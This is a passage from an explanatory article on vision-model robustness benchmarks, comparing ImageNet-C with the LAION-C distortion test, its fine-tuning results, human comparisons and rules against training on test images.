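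The third argument is that the new benchmark is harder. The best models' scores had levelled off on a 16-category version of ImageNet-C but still varied widely on the new benchmark. This is the weakest of the three arguments, because the researchers had set the strongest level of each new distortion so that either people or a vision transformer would do no better than chance. The low scores at that level are partly a result of this choice, and they don't necessarily show that the test is unfamiliar to the models.

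It is plausible, but unproven without a direct test, that models do better on ImageNet-C because they saw blurred and noisy images in training. Such a test would compare two models trained on the same web images, except that the second model's training set would leave out the blurred and noisy ones. If the second model did much worse on ImageNet-C, familiarity with such images would be the explanation.

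### Six artificial distortions

The new benchmark replaces ImageNet-C's corruptions with six distortions that hardly ever occur on the web. It applies each distortion at five levels to 273 ImageNet validation photographs from each of 16 broad categories, which makes about 131,000 images. To check that the distorted images were still recognisable in principle, the researchers took a large vision transformer pretrained on LAION and fine-tuned it on more than 336,000 training images with the same distortions. The table gives the model's accuracy.

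| Distortion | What it does | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Rebuilds the picture from small tiles, each a different picture of similar colour | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture as bent vertical strokes | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Glitched | Shifts segments of the image and its colour channels | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Changes the brightness of cells in a checkerboard pattern | 88.2% | 97.8% |
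| Geometric shapes | Covers the picture with squares, circles and stars | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | Pastes patches of other images over the picture | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| None | – | 99.8% | 99.2% |

Average accuracy over the six distortions rose from 57% to 88%, recovering roughly 70% of the loss. Matched training was still very effective in 2025, nine years after Vasiljevic and colleagues' blur experiments. The 42-point gain on vertical lines suggests that this distortion was new to the model. The luminance checkerboard was evidently easier, since the model reached 88.2% on it without any special training.

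*LAION-C* also brings back the human comparison that ImageNet-C had dropped. Nineteen students completed 11,400 trials in a darkened laboratory, with 2.5 seconds to view each image and a bonus for good scores. The best models matched the best people on mosaics, glitches and vertical lines, except at the strongest level of vertical lines, where people were ahead. The best model was far ahead of the best person on the other three distortions.

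If these distortions are unfamiliar to the models, this is the best evidence so far that the progress since 2018 didn't come only from training on the test corruptions. But in each condition the researchers compared the best of 58 vision models with the best of 19 people, and the larger group was more likely to produce a high score by chance. People also still did better than most of the models on mosaics and glitches.

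Surveillance cameras don't produce mosaics or stickers, so a good score on the six distortions is of little direct use to someone with blurred images. ImageNet-C's corruptions are realistic but, unlike the six distortions, are probably familiar to models trained on web images. It is hard to see how one test could be both realistic and unfamiliar, because whatever cameras commonly do to pictures will end up on the web.

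### What is left of the rule

Models trained on web data don't break ImageNet-C's rule as Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote it. Both versions of the rule allow ImageNet's training set plus any other training sets a researcher wishes to include, and forbid or discourage only training on the corruptions themselves. A model therefore complies even if its training data happened to include thousands of blurred pictures. Its score is still a fair measure of how well it handles blur and noise, which is what a camera operator needs to know, but is no longer good evidence of how it handles degradations absent from its training data.

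*LAION-C* also asks others not to train on its images, except for analysis. This request has the same long-term weakness, since the images and code are public and a later web collection could include examples.

Researchers who deliberately train on ImageNet-C's corruptions have handled the rule against doing so in different ways. In 2020, Rusak and colleagues trained on Gaussian noise and also reported an average without the three noise corruptions, so the rest of the test remained meaningful. BIRD, a 2025 method for transferring robustness between networks, swaps the test and development sets by training on the main corruptions and testing on the four extra ones that Hendrycks and Dietterich had meant for development.
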